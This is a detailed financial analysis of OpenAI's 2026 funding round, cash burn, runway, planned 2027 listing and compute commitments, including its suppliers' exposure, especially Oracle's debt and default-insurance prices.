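OpenAI responded to the doubts in December by citing its 1.2 billion weekly users and growth of more than 70% in annualised revenue during the third quarter. According to Faisal, it told the Financial Times that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled. It has also told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, after $35 billion in 2026.

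The 70% is compatible with the 50% growth in quarterly revenue. The 70% compares the end of September with the end of June, while the 50% compares the whole third quarter with the whole second quarter. When growth speeds up within a quarter, comparing the ends of the quarters gives a higher figure.

OpenAI's number of users is a strength. Weekly users have increased by about a third since the spring, and only about one in twelve pays. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February, and in August it said its advertising revenue was $1 billion a year. That is less than $1 a year for each user who doesn't pay, so advertising revenue has plenty of room to grow if users tolerate more advertising.

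At $1.25 trillion, investors are paying

1,250 ÷ 35 = about 36 times the revenue expected for 2026, and

1,250 ÷ 105 = about 12 times the revenue expected for 2027.

Most of the case for the price therefore depends on the 2027 forecast, which requires revenue to triple in a year. Revenue is on course to grow 2.7-fold in 2026, from $13.1 billion, so OpenAI would have to grow faster from a much larger base. Anthropic has shown that such growth is possible, with revenue rising from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third.

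OpenAI's forecasts of $35 billion in revenue for 2026 and $70 billion in annualised revenue by December do not fit together well. If first-quarter revenue was $5.7 billion, revenue for the first nine months was about $22.4 billion. A total of $35 billion would leave $12.6 billion for the last quarter, or $4.2 billion a month, the same as in September. But if annualised revenue rose steadily to $70 billion by December, the last quarter would bring in nearly $16 billion and the year about $38 billion. The $35 billion forecast may be cautious or out of date. It would also be consistent with the Wall Street Journal's report of 4 December that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets.

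For OpenAI to bring in $105 billion in 2027, its annualised revenue would have to grow by about 6% a month if it starts from $70 billion in December 2026, or about 11% a month if it starts from $50 billion. It grew by about 19% a month in the third quarter of 2026, but only 6% to 7% a month in the first half.

OpenAI's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks its growth has stalled, but it does not address the losses or the opaque accounts. Even if every figure in it is right, investors still can't work out how much OpenAI would lose in earning $105 billion.

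### Were the doubts about OpenAI or about AI?

Anthropic's valuation was also below expectations, by a larger percentage than OpenAI's. Price alone might suggest that investors had lost more enthusiasm for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | $2 trillion, an expectation | $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, its own ask or view |
| Price of the sale | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
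| Difference | 25% lower | 11% to 17% lower |
| Shares sold | All those offered, plus 15% extra | 55% of the reduced $20 billion target by value |

The falls in price suggest a common cause, such as the slump in AI shares, but the difference in sales suggests that something about OpenAI or its offer put buyers off. OpenAI's smaller price cut may be part of the reason, because a seller who refuses to lower the price further usually sells less.

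A shared slump could explain some of this pattern without any special doubt about OpenAI, but probably not all of it, because Anthropic raised its price above the proposed range during the slump. OpenAI set its price on 22 October, two weeks before the worst day. Anthropic set its final price on 18 November, when it already knew how far the market had fallen. The same fall in demand could therefore reduce the number of shares OpenAI sold but lower the price of Anthropic's.

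At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, or 24 times if it counted partner sales in a way closer to OpenAI's. OpenAI's asking price was 31 times its revenue on the same basis. At Anthropic's multiples, OpenAI would have been worth roughly $880 billion to $960 billion, about a quarter less than it asked. Investors had a reason to expect a discount rather than a premium, since OpenAI was growing at about the same rate as Anthropic and losing far more money.

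That estimate changes quickly with Anthropic's share price. At the closing price on 3 December, Anthropic's multiple was about 32, and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion no longer looked expensive by comparison. If AI shares hold their value and OpenAI still can't fill the round, doubts about the company will become a much better explanation for the shortfall than the slump.

The percentages are only loosely comparable. Nobody had offered to buy Anthropic at $2 trillion, and MarketWatch gave the expected range as $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so the final price was 25% below the top of that range but equal to the bottom. OpenAI's starting figure came from a seller with an interest in aiming high. Anthropic's buyers could also resell their shares the next day, while OpenAI's had to accept a long wait and less information. Some investors who turned OpenAI down may have objected to those terms and might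 still buy its shares once it is listed.

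## How long would the money last, and what else can OpenAI draw on?

OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). At that rate, the $11 billion from the first close would last about three months. But OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, so it doesn't need the new round to pay its bills this winter.

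OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and expected in February to burn $25 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The new forecast for 2026 is $45 billion, 80% higher. The extra $20 billion equals the full amount OpenAI now hopes to raise in its round. The figures come from people familiar with the company's finances, and OpenAI has not confirmed them, according to *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026).

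Weak sales did not cause the overrun. OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion for 2026, about 16% more than it had forecast before. Revenue plus burn gives a rough measure of how much cash a company spends. If the earlier revenue forecast of about $30 billion dates from February too, OpenAI planned to spend

$30 billion + $25 billion = $55 billion, and is now spending $35 billion + $45 billion = $80 billion.

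Spending is therefore about 45% above plan. 杨 attributes the cash outflow mainly to compute contracts and hardware development.

Cash burn can differ widely from the operating loss, which counts shares given to staff as an expense and spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter but a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion.

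### How many months each sum would cover

At a burn of $45 billion a year, or $3.75 billion a month, the $11 billion raised so far would last 2.9 months. A full round would last 5.3 months, and the $30 billion that OpenAI sought in September would have lasted 8 months.

The average hides a sharp acceleration. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other nine months, or $4.6 billion a month. The pace at the end of the year may be higher still. If the burn in the second and third quarters was about as large as the adjusted operating losses of $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion, the fourth quarter has to account for

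45 − 3.7 − 10.1 − 10.9 = $20.3 billion, or $6.8 billion a month.

OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, a little less than in 2026. This forecast depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion. The extra $70 billion of revenue would more than cover a $65 billion rise in cash spending, from $80 billion to about $145 billion. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending still rose to $145 billion, OpenAI would burn $75 billion.

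| Pace of cash burn | Per month | $11 billion lasts | $20 billion lasts | $30 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | $3.3 billion | 3.3 months | 6.0 months | 9.0 months |
| Average for 2026 | $3.75 billion | 2.9 months | 5.3 months | 8.0 months |
| Average for April to December 2026 | $4.6 billion | 2.4 months | 4.4 months | 6.5 months |
| 2027 if revenue only doubles | $6.25 billion | 1.8 months | 3.2 months | 4.8 months |
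| Fourth quarter of 2026, if earlier burn matched the adjusted losses | $6.8 billion | 1.6 months | 3.0 months | 4.4 months |

Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*, describes the round as money to tide OpenAI over until its IPO. At the average spending pace for 2026, $30 billion would have lasted eight months from the first close in early November, until early July 2027, just after the period in which OpenAI plans to list. This match may be a coincidence, because OpenAI may have expected a lower burn when it set the target. At the same pace, the $11 billion runs out in early February 2027.

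All these figures ignore the cash that OpenAI already had.

### The cash in hand

The Chinese news brief *OpenAI预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元 远高于年初预计的250亿美元* (中财网, 2026) attributes the figure of more than $100 billion at the end of September to people familiar with the matter. Ehsan and 杨 give the same amount, but all three accounts seem to be based on The Information's report, so they count as one source.

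The amount is plausible only if Nvidia has paid most of the $30 billion it promised in March. By PitchBook's count, OpenAI had raised about $59 billion in equity before the March round. It burned $8 billion of that in 2025 alone, so it had at most $51 billion at the start of 2026. By the end of September, Amazon had paid $15 billion, SoftBank $20 billion and the smaller investors $12 billion. That brings the total to at most $98 billion before subtracting the year's burn, which had probably reached at least $25 billion by then. Nvidia's money would fill the gap, although Amazon may also have bought some shares early, or OpenAI may have borrowed.

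SoftBank's last $10 billion arrived on 1 October, one day too late to count in the September figure. Adding it and the first close, and subtracting a fourth-quarter burn of $14 billion to $20 billion, gives

100 + 10 + 11 − (14 to 20) = $101 billion to $107 billion at the end of 2026.

If OpenAI then burns $40 billion in 2027 as forecast, it will still have $61 billion to $67 billion at the end of that year without raising more money.

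The years after that look more expensive. In a July presentation, OpenAI put its negative free cash flow for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Dina (2026) relays in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Negative free cash flow, or cash burn, is the amount by which a business's spending, including on equipment, exceeds the cash it brings in. Subtracting $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI's cash would run out around the end of 2028. This estimate is rough because the presentation predates the new forecast for 2026, and OpenAI may have changed its plans for later years too.

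Filling the round would add $9 billion, less than two months of cash burn at the 2028 pace. Even the $19 billion missing from the September target would add only three and a half months. The shortfall is large compared with the target but makes little difference to when OpenAI runs out of money.

### What OpenAI could borrow

OpenAI can borrow a little more than $5 billion from banks at short notice. Its credit lines, which are banks' promises to lend up to a limit when asked, came to $4.7 billion in March. Bank of America added $520 million in July, which made it one of OpenAI's largest lenders, according to Reuters' *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026). Since $520 million was enough to rank that high, banks must have lent OpenAI little. All of this credit would last OpenAI about six weeks.

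Bank of America had previously refused to lend to OpenAI. It changed its mind partly because it wanted a role in selling the shares at the IPO, according to *美国银行转向支持OpenAI，提供5.2亿美元信贷额度争取IPO承销资格*, a brief by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Fees from a very large IPO can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, so a bank may make a loan that it would otherwise consider too risky. The credit line is therefore weak evidence that banks trust OpenAI to repay large debts.

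Bonds could bring in far more. Dina reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, plans to use the debt markets to fund its growth, but that borrowing is expensive because it has no credit rating (a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay) from the major agencies. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September bankers were pressing for both companies to win investment-grade ratings quickly.

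OpenAI and Anthropic hoped for BBB-, S&P's lowest investment-grade rating. It would let them sell bonds to insurers, banks and other investors whose rules limit them to safer debt, as 鲍 explains in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*. S&P downgraded Oracle, a software and cloud company, to the same rating in the summer because of its heavy debts and spending on data centres, even though Oracle had made an operating profit of more than $20 billion in its last financial year. OpenAI would be seeking that rating while losing more than $13 billion in a single quarter.

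The best argument for a good credit rating is OpenAI's high valuation, since a company that can sell shares can use the proceeds to repay its debts. A trillion-dollar valuation also means shareholders would lose a great deal before bondholders lost anything. But this protection is weakest when lenders need it most, because a company in trouble struggles to sell shares. Bondholders also get no extra return if OpenAI becomes hugely profitable, so the hopes that support its share price are worth much less to them.

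A good rating might not make the debt cheap either. 鲍 notes that investors demanded a higher return on SpaceX's bonds than its rating implied. On $20 billion of bonds, an interest rate of 9% instead of 6% would cost OpenAI an extra $600 million a year.

Lenders also seem wary of accepting OpenAI shares as the only security for a loan. SoftBank wanted to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, but the talks stalled. In July it reopened them and offered a corporate guarantee, according to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a guarantee lets banks claim repayment from SoftBank itself if the shares lose their value.

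SoftBank could still borrow on a large scale. In September it arranged a two-year loan of $11.9 billion from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). SoftBank has other assets to repay its lenders with, but its loans help OpenAI only when it spends the money on new OpenAI shares, and each loan makes the next harder to get.

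Suppliers can also help OpenAI borrow. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) reported that Nvidia might guarantee a loan for a group of OpenAI data centres. Such a loan could reduce what OpenAI has to pay up front for the data centres, but it would not cover salaries or other running costs.

| Source of money | Amount | Limits |
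|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of September 2026 | More than $100 billion | OpenAI is spending it at several billion dollars a month |
| SoftBank's last March instalment | $10 billion | Already paid, on 1 October |
| First close | $11 billion | Already paid, on 6 November |
| Rest of the round | Up to $9 billion | OpenAI is still looking for buyers |
| Amazon's remaining March commitment | Up to $35 billion | Due only after a milestone or a US listing |
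| Bank credit lines | Just over $5 billion | OpenAI has to repay what it uses |
| Bonds | No known sale in 2026 | OpenAI has no credit rating |
| IPO | Tens of billions of dollars | Planned for the first half of 2027 |

Individual investors could supply part of the missing $9 billion, but the amount they invested in the March round would cover less than a month of OpenAI's cash burn at its average 2026 rate.

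### The 2027 listing

The IPO is the only source in the table that could raise an amount comparable to OpenAI's cash reserves. OpenAI filed its draft papers confidentially in June, which lets the SEC review them before the public sees them. OpenAI has to publish them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so outsiders could see full accounts in the spring of 2027 if the timetable holds.

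Anthropic sold about 6% of its shares in its IPO. If OpenAI sold the same percentage, it would raise about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or $60 billion at $1 trillion. At the cash burn forecast for 2027, $75 billion would last 22 months and $60 billion would last 18. Even at the lower valuation, OpenAI would raise twice as much as it sought in September.

A US listing would also oblige Amazon to buy the remaining $35 billion of OpenAI shares under their agreement at the March price. The published terms set no minimum price for the IPO, although some of the agreement is confidential. OpenAI therefore has an incentive to list even if the market offers a disappointing price.

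Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment on AI improved quickly. In July, Reuters wrote that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion. A listing between those two figures would meet the July target but give OpenAI's newest investors a loss.

An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said of their valuations, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." The investor presumably meant that OpenAI should be worth much less. OpenAI's valuation was 17% below Anthropic's at Anthropic's IPO price. Anthropic's shares then rose, and by the close on 30 November the gap was 35% on a like-for-like, fully diluted basis, already wider than the investor's 20% threshold. The Financial Times put Anthropic at only $1.4 trillion, probably because it used the narrower share count.

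### What a lower price would do to November's investors

The November investors would be the first to lose money in a cheap IPO, because they paid the most. After the first close, OpenAI's post-money valuation was $1.261 trillion. If the stock market valued the company at $1 trillion before the new money from the IPO, each of their shares would be worth

1,000 ÷ 1,261 = 79% of what they paid.

| Valuation at the IPO, before new money | Value of the $11 billion invested in November | Gain or loss since November | Gain since March |
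|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $13.1 billion | +19% | +75% |
| $1.1 trillion | $9.6 billion | −13% | +28% |
| $1 trillion | $8.7 billion | −21% | +16% |
| $900 billion | $7.9 billion | −29% | +5% |

The table ignores any shares OpenAI issues to staff or other investors before the IPO, which would lower all the results slightly. Investors who bought in March would still make money at every price shown. An investor who bought in both rounds, as SoftBank reportedly did, could accept an IPO at $1 trillion more easily than one who bought only in November.

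These would be paper losses until the investors sold. But early shareholders often have to agree not to sell for some months after an IPO, and the price could fall further in that time.

Some of the companies that Gornall and Strebulaev studied had promised their newest investors a return at the IPO or a veto over an IPO at a low price. If OpenAI had guaranteed the November price in full and then listed at $1 trillion, it would have to give the November investors another $2.3 billion of shares, or about 0.2% of the company, which would dilute the other owners. A veto would give the investors more power over OpenAI, since they could delay both the listing and Amazon's money.

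Preferred shareholders have the right to be paid first, which makes their shares safer in a low-priced takeover. They usually lose that right in an IPO, because preferred shares normally convert into common shares.

News accounts of the November round mention no guarantee, veto or other special protection for investors, but the contracts are private and may contain one. A guarantee against a low IPO price, for example, would make investors more willing to accept a $1.25 trillion valuation, so their acceptance would be weaker evidence of what they thought OpenAI was worth.

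### A convenience or a warning?

OpenAI's behaviour in October is consistent with a company that didn't need the money immediately. When investors cut their commitments, it sought less money and kept the price the same. A company about to run out of cash would more likely have lowered the price until it raised enough. A week earlier, CNBC's sources had called the round "opportunistic", which is believable given that OpenAI had more than $100 billion in the bank.

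OpenAI has good reasons to raise money before it needs it. Its forecast for 2026 was wrong by $20 billion, so a reserve that looks ample today could shrink quickly. Suppliers and lenders also prefer a customer with plenty of cash. And a company that does not need money urgently can more easily refuse a low price by postponing its IPO if the market is bad.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI was under more pressure. It extended the window for commitments, and Faisal reports that one adviser spoke of "arm twisting" of existing investors. If OpenAI had only wanted a convenient top-up, it could have closed the round at $11 billion. Perhaps it kept going less for the cash than because an unfilled round would look bad shortly before an IPO.

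OpenAI's own longer forecasts show it burning about $250 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. The September cash, SoftBank's last instalment and the first close cover $121 billion of that. The rest of the round and Amazon's money would bring the total to $165 billion, leaving about $85 billion to come from the IPO, bonds or further share sales. An IPO the size of Anthropic's could supply most or all of that, but only if investors bought far more OpenAI shares than they have this autumn.

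OpenAI does not appear to need this round to get through 2027. It can reach its planned IPO without the missing $9 billion, and could probably delay the listing until 2028 if necessary. The shortfall is a warning about its finances after that, and the problem would become urgent much sooner if revenue disappointed. If revenue only doubled in 2027 while spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would end the year with $26 billion to $32 billion, enough for four or five months. It would have to cut spending well before then, or sell shares at whatever price investors offered.

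## What does the shortfall mean for OpenAI's compute plans?

OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, a figure the Financial Times found in a company presentation from July (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). The $9 billion still missing from the reduced round would cover less than three weeks of spending at the plan's average pace. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so other companies raise the money to build the data centres. The shortfall could still affect construction if those companies' lenders began to doubt that OpenAI would pay its rent.

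### What OpenAI has agreed to buy

By mid-November, OpenAI had signed computing contracts with a face value of $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Two months earlier, Parekh's *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (2026) put the total at about $750 billion. The two counts probably rely on many of the same announcements, so their agreement is only slight evidence that they are accurate.

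| Supplier | Face value | Capacity and period | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | 4.5 gigawatts over roughly five years | Terms not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | – | Terms not disclosed |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Includes 2 gigawatts on Amazon's own chips | Terms not disclosed |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | – | Partly |
| Cerebras, a chipmaker | About $20 billion | – | Partly |

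SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) gives the capacity and length of the Oracle contract. CoreWeave's total grew in three steps during 2025, according to Fierce Network. The amounts for Amazon and Cerebras are estimates by subtraction. AIStockWire gives a combined $42.4 billion for CoreWeave and Cerebras, and subtracting CoreWeave's share leaves $20 billion for Cerebras. Subtracting all the other providers from the overall total leaves $138 billion. If all of that is Amazon's, about $100 billion must have come after its first contract, which dates from November 2025 and was worth $38 billion. OpenAI also has an arrangement with Google, as Peers notes in *AWS Joins OpenAI Club*, but AIStockWire's article gives no value for it.

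Older totals are hard to compare with this one. In the autumn of 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* reported deals for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity, which OpenAI executives expected to cost about $50 billion per gigawatt. The $1 trillion was the estimated cost of building this capacity, regardless of who paid, and it included deals with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD that are not in the table. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The July figure of $856 billion is 43% higher, although Stan warns that it includes "infrastructure" and the February figure may not. OpenAI's plans were therefore probably growing in the months before it sought $30 billion.

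Little is known about how firmly the contracts bind OpenAI. Some compute contracts are "take-or-pay", so the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the computers. Others let the customer cancel part of the order. AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, or 94% of the total. Anthropic's IPO filings do set out the terms, and AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of its contracts as non-cancelable. OpenAI will probably have to disclose similar details before its own listing. Some contracts are worth "up to" a certain sum, and the face values count the maximum, so OpenAI could end up paying less even if it cancels nothing.

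Announcements outside the table are often even less binding. The Emirati investors' part of the November round would give OpenAI an option to lease capacity, which it could leave unused at little or no cost. A letter of intent records a plan that either side can usually drop. In April, Reuters' *List of Major AI Infrastructure Deals to Meet Booming Demand* (2026) listed eight deals for OpenAI, but the Amazon entry described talks about an investment, so the number of deals is a poor guide to what OpenAI owes.

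OpenAI's July plan exceeds its signed contracts by about $126 billion. Some of this gap may be leases and chip purchases that AIStockWire leaves out, and some of the signed contracts may run past 2030. But if even half of the gap is planned spending that isn't under contract, OpenAI could cut $19 billion of compute without breaking a contract.

### Who pays for a data centre, and when

OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. Its contract with Oracle alone covers more than seven times what it used at the end of 2024.

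Several other companies can cover the upfront costs of building OpenAI's data centers. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe builds the site and acts as landlord. Oracle owns the chips and leases them to OpenAI, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. The developer typically borrows to put up the buildings, Oracle borrows to buy the chips, and OpenAI starts paying when it can use the computers.

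The Oracle contract gives a rough idea of the rent:

$300 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 4.5 gigawatts = $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year.

Suppose a gigawatt costs $50 billion and takes two years to build. The supplier and its landlord spend that money before OpenAI pays anything beyond a possible deposit. OpenAI then pays rent of $13.3 billion a year, or $67 billion over five years. $9 billion would cover less than a fifth of the cost if OpenAI had to build the site itself, but it would cover about eight months' rent on the whole gigawatt. A missing billion of equity therefore does not remove a billion dollars' worth of data centres, and it has no immediate effect on a site still under construction.

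This holds only as long as suppliers are willing to wait for their money, and some customers pay earlier. In its results for the financial year that ended in May, Oracle said customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware, which reduced the amount Oracle had to raise. It did not name the customers, but OpenAI signed its contract in September 2025 and most of the prepaid business came with contracts from December onwards, so much of it probably belongs to others.

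Early payments seem to have become important to Oracle, judging by its accounts. It spent $28.5 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter to August 2026, but its free cash flow was only negative $5.4 billion, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). Its operations must therefore have brought in about $23 billion. They brought in about $32 billion in the whole previous year, going by the figures in SiliconANGLE (2026). Customer prepayments are a likely reason for the jump.

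### The missing money beside the compute bill

It is hard to estimate how much OpenAI will pay for compute alone in 2026 or 2027, but the amount can't exceed its total cash spending. OpenAI's forecasts imply total cash spending of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027.

| Yardstick | Amount | $9 billion as a share | $19 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cash spending in 2026 | About $80 billion | 11% | 24% |
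| All cash spending in 2027, forecast | About $145 billion | 6% | 13% |
| Compute and infrastructure, yearly average for 2026–2030 | $171 billion | 5% | 11% |
| Oracle contract, yearly average | $60 billion | 15% | 32% |

The $19 billion is the gap between the first close and the September target. Since compute is only part of cash spending, either sum is a larger share of the compute bill than the first two rows show. Even so, the $9 billion is probably well under a quarter of this year's bill. Its share of later bills will fall quickly, because to average $171 billion a year, OpenAI would have to spend far more than that towards 2030.

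Using the round to judge the plan for 2030 is a bit like judging whether a family can afford a house from one month's savings. The income matters much more. OpenAI's July presentation put revenue at roughly $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030, and the company has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027. If revenue grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, the five years would bring in about

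36 + 105 + 157 + 234 + 350 = $882 billion.

The same presentation put cash burn over the period at $278 billion. Customers would therefore supply about three dollars for every dollar that OpenAI needed from its reserves, investors and lenders. If revenue were 10% lower than projected, OpenAI would take in $88 billion less, almost ten times the round's shortfall.

OpenAI may already be falling behind. It was missing its revenue goal for the fourth quarter of 2026 by nearly 20%, according to a Reuters report summarised in BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. The company has struggled to increase sales since September, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026). *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the slowdown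 to the weak reception of the company's latest model. One poor quarter may not be a good guide to 2027, but a 20% miss that year would leave OpenAI $21 billion short, more than the gap between the first close and the September target.

### What has changed at the building sites

Oracle, the supplier with the largest contract, announced on 20 November that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI. The Abilene campus was nearly complete, and OpenAI had already trained its Astra-6 model there. The next large campus, Shackelford, had all its permits, and Oracle expected to hand over racks of Nvidia's new chips there within weeks, as Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.

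Oracle made the statement two weeks after OpenAI's first close, when the shortfall was public knowledge. Oracle has an obvious interest in sounding confident, and it answered critics in advance by declaring that any press report to the contrary would be false, without saying which reports it meant. But a listed company can be sued for misleading investors about its funding, so the claim deserves more weight than ordinary publicity.

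Oracle had also raised $20 billion earlier in November by selling bonds and shares. That is as much as OpenAI hopes to get from its entire round, and Oracle raised it in a terrible month for technology shares. OpenAI will benefit from the money without giving up any of its own shares, although it will eventually pay for it through its rent.

The clearest financing delay at one of OpenAI's builders began before OpenAI's round ran into trouble, so the shortfall cannot have caused it. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer building for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, wanted to sell shares on the stock market. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a 25 September report by the financial news service IFR that SB Energy had postponed the sale because investors would not accept the $50 billion valuation it wanted. OpenAI met similar resistance and cut its own price almost four weeks later.

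SB Energy's filing also shows how far off some of the promised compute is. The company reports a backlog of about $439 billion but expects to turn only about $1 billion of it into revenue within 24 months. It calls the backlog "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions". If OpenAI is the customer for most of it, the large bills will arrive in late 2028 or later.

None of these accounts mentions a contract that OpenAI has cancelled or a site that it has given up since September. This is weak evidence that its plans are unchanged, because customers and suppliers can agree to move a delivery date and don't have to announce small changes. Some sites may also be late for reasons unrelated to money. AIStockWire has reported that eight towns in Ohio voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts (0.025 gigawatts). It is unclear whether any of OpenAI's planned sites is in one of these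 towns, but a ban would stop even a well-funded project.

### How much suppliers depend on OpenAI

The argument that the round changes little is strongest for Microsoft and Amazon, which together hold more than half of OpenAI's signed contracts by value. Both have large, profitable businesses that do not depend on OpenAI, so their lenders have little reason to study its fundraising.

Oracle is much more exposed. At the end of August it had $664 billion of contracted future revenue, nearly ten times its revenue in the last financial year. About 45% of the contracted revenue depends on OpenAI, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), which is consistent with a $300 billion contract. At its investor day in October, Oracle (2026) forecast revenue of at least $225 billion for its 2030 financial year. Average annual revenue from the OpenAI contract would be more than a quarter of that.

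Investors liked the forecast, and Oracle's shares jumped 13% on the afternoon of 28 October, as Prior (2026) reports in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value*. The jump came six days after OpenAI cut its price and in the middle of the October sell-off, so investors still had confidence in a supplier that relied heavily on OpenAI.

Oracle's shares fell more than 9% to below $100 on 4 December, after the report on OpenAI's missed revenue targets, according to 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026). They had lost half their value since the start of the year. The newspaper attributes the fall to doubts that Oracle would recover its spending on data centres and keep up with its debts.

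Oracle's claim to be "fully funded" probably depends on OpenAI too. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year (December 2027 to May 2028), and its plans until then presumably include OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would still owe its own landlords and would need more money. It has signed $288 billion of data-centre leases that have yet to begin, on top of $125.3 billion of debt.

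Dubitsky describes OpenAI as "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating". OpenAI has no credit rating, so Oracle borrows for it at the rates a rated company gets. Dubitsky has been predicting trouble at Oracle since December 2025 and thinks its rating should be six notches lower. The agencies are far less pessimistic, but S&P's summer downgrade left Oracle only one notch above junk.

### What lenders make of OpenAI's troubles

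OpenAI has no widely traded bonds, so investors' view of its credit has to be inferred from its suppliers' debt. The most useful measure is the price of a credit default swap, a contract that insures a lender against a borrower's failure to pay. On 4 December, a five-year swap on Oracle's debt cost a record 384.87 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a year, or about $385,000 to insure $10 million.

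One can turn this price into a rough probability. If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, the insurer stands to lose 60%, and

3.85% ÷ 0.6 = 6.4% a year,

or about 27% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, since insurers want a profit for bearing it. A year earlier, when the insurance cost less than 60 basis points, the same calculation gave less than 5%.

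| Date | Cost of insuring Oracle's debt, in basis points | News about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Under 60 | – |
| 12 November 2026 | Around 300 | First close of $11 billion six days earlier |
| Around 30 November | 371 | – |
| 3 December | About 364 | Report on 1 December that the round was still not full |
| 4 December | 385 | Report of missed revenue targets |

The figure for 12 November comes from Dubitsky, the next from 中财网 and the last from BriefTea. Subtracting the rise BriefTea reports for 4 December gives the figure for 3 December.

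Investors in OpenAI's suppliers seem to care more about its revenue than its fundraising. The price of insuring Oracle's debt jumped by 21 points when the report on OpenAI's revenue appeared, but did not rise in the two days after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to fill its round. On 8 October, when the Financial Times published the lower figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%, according to CNBC figures quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

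A few days of prices aren't conclusive, though. AI shares were rising at the start of December, which may have hidden a reaction to the fundraising report. Investors had also known since 30 October that OpenAI was having trouble, so some of the rise during November may reflect the round.

Most of the long climb has other explanations. Oracle borrowed $43 billion in its last financial year and spent far more cash than it took in. The cost of insuring SpaceX's debt also reached a record in late November (Duprey, 2026, *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*), even though SpaceX does not depend on OpenAI the way Oracle does. By early November, according to Ma (2026) in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, people were asking whether there was enough capital to finance everyone's AI plans. OpenAI's suppliers would have faced more expensive credit even if its round had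 filled on the first day.

Expensive credit is a problem for OpenAI whatever the cause. On 4 December the yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds reached 8.47%, which is roughly the annual return a buyer would earn by holding them until repayment. In the earlier example, five years of rent exceeded the construction cost of a gigawatt by $17 billion. Interest on $50 billion over those five years would be $15 billion at 6% and $21 billion at 8.47%. At the higher rate, the supplier would lose money unless the chips and buildings kept some of their value.

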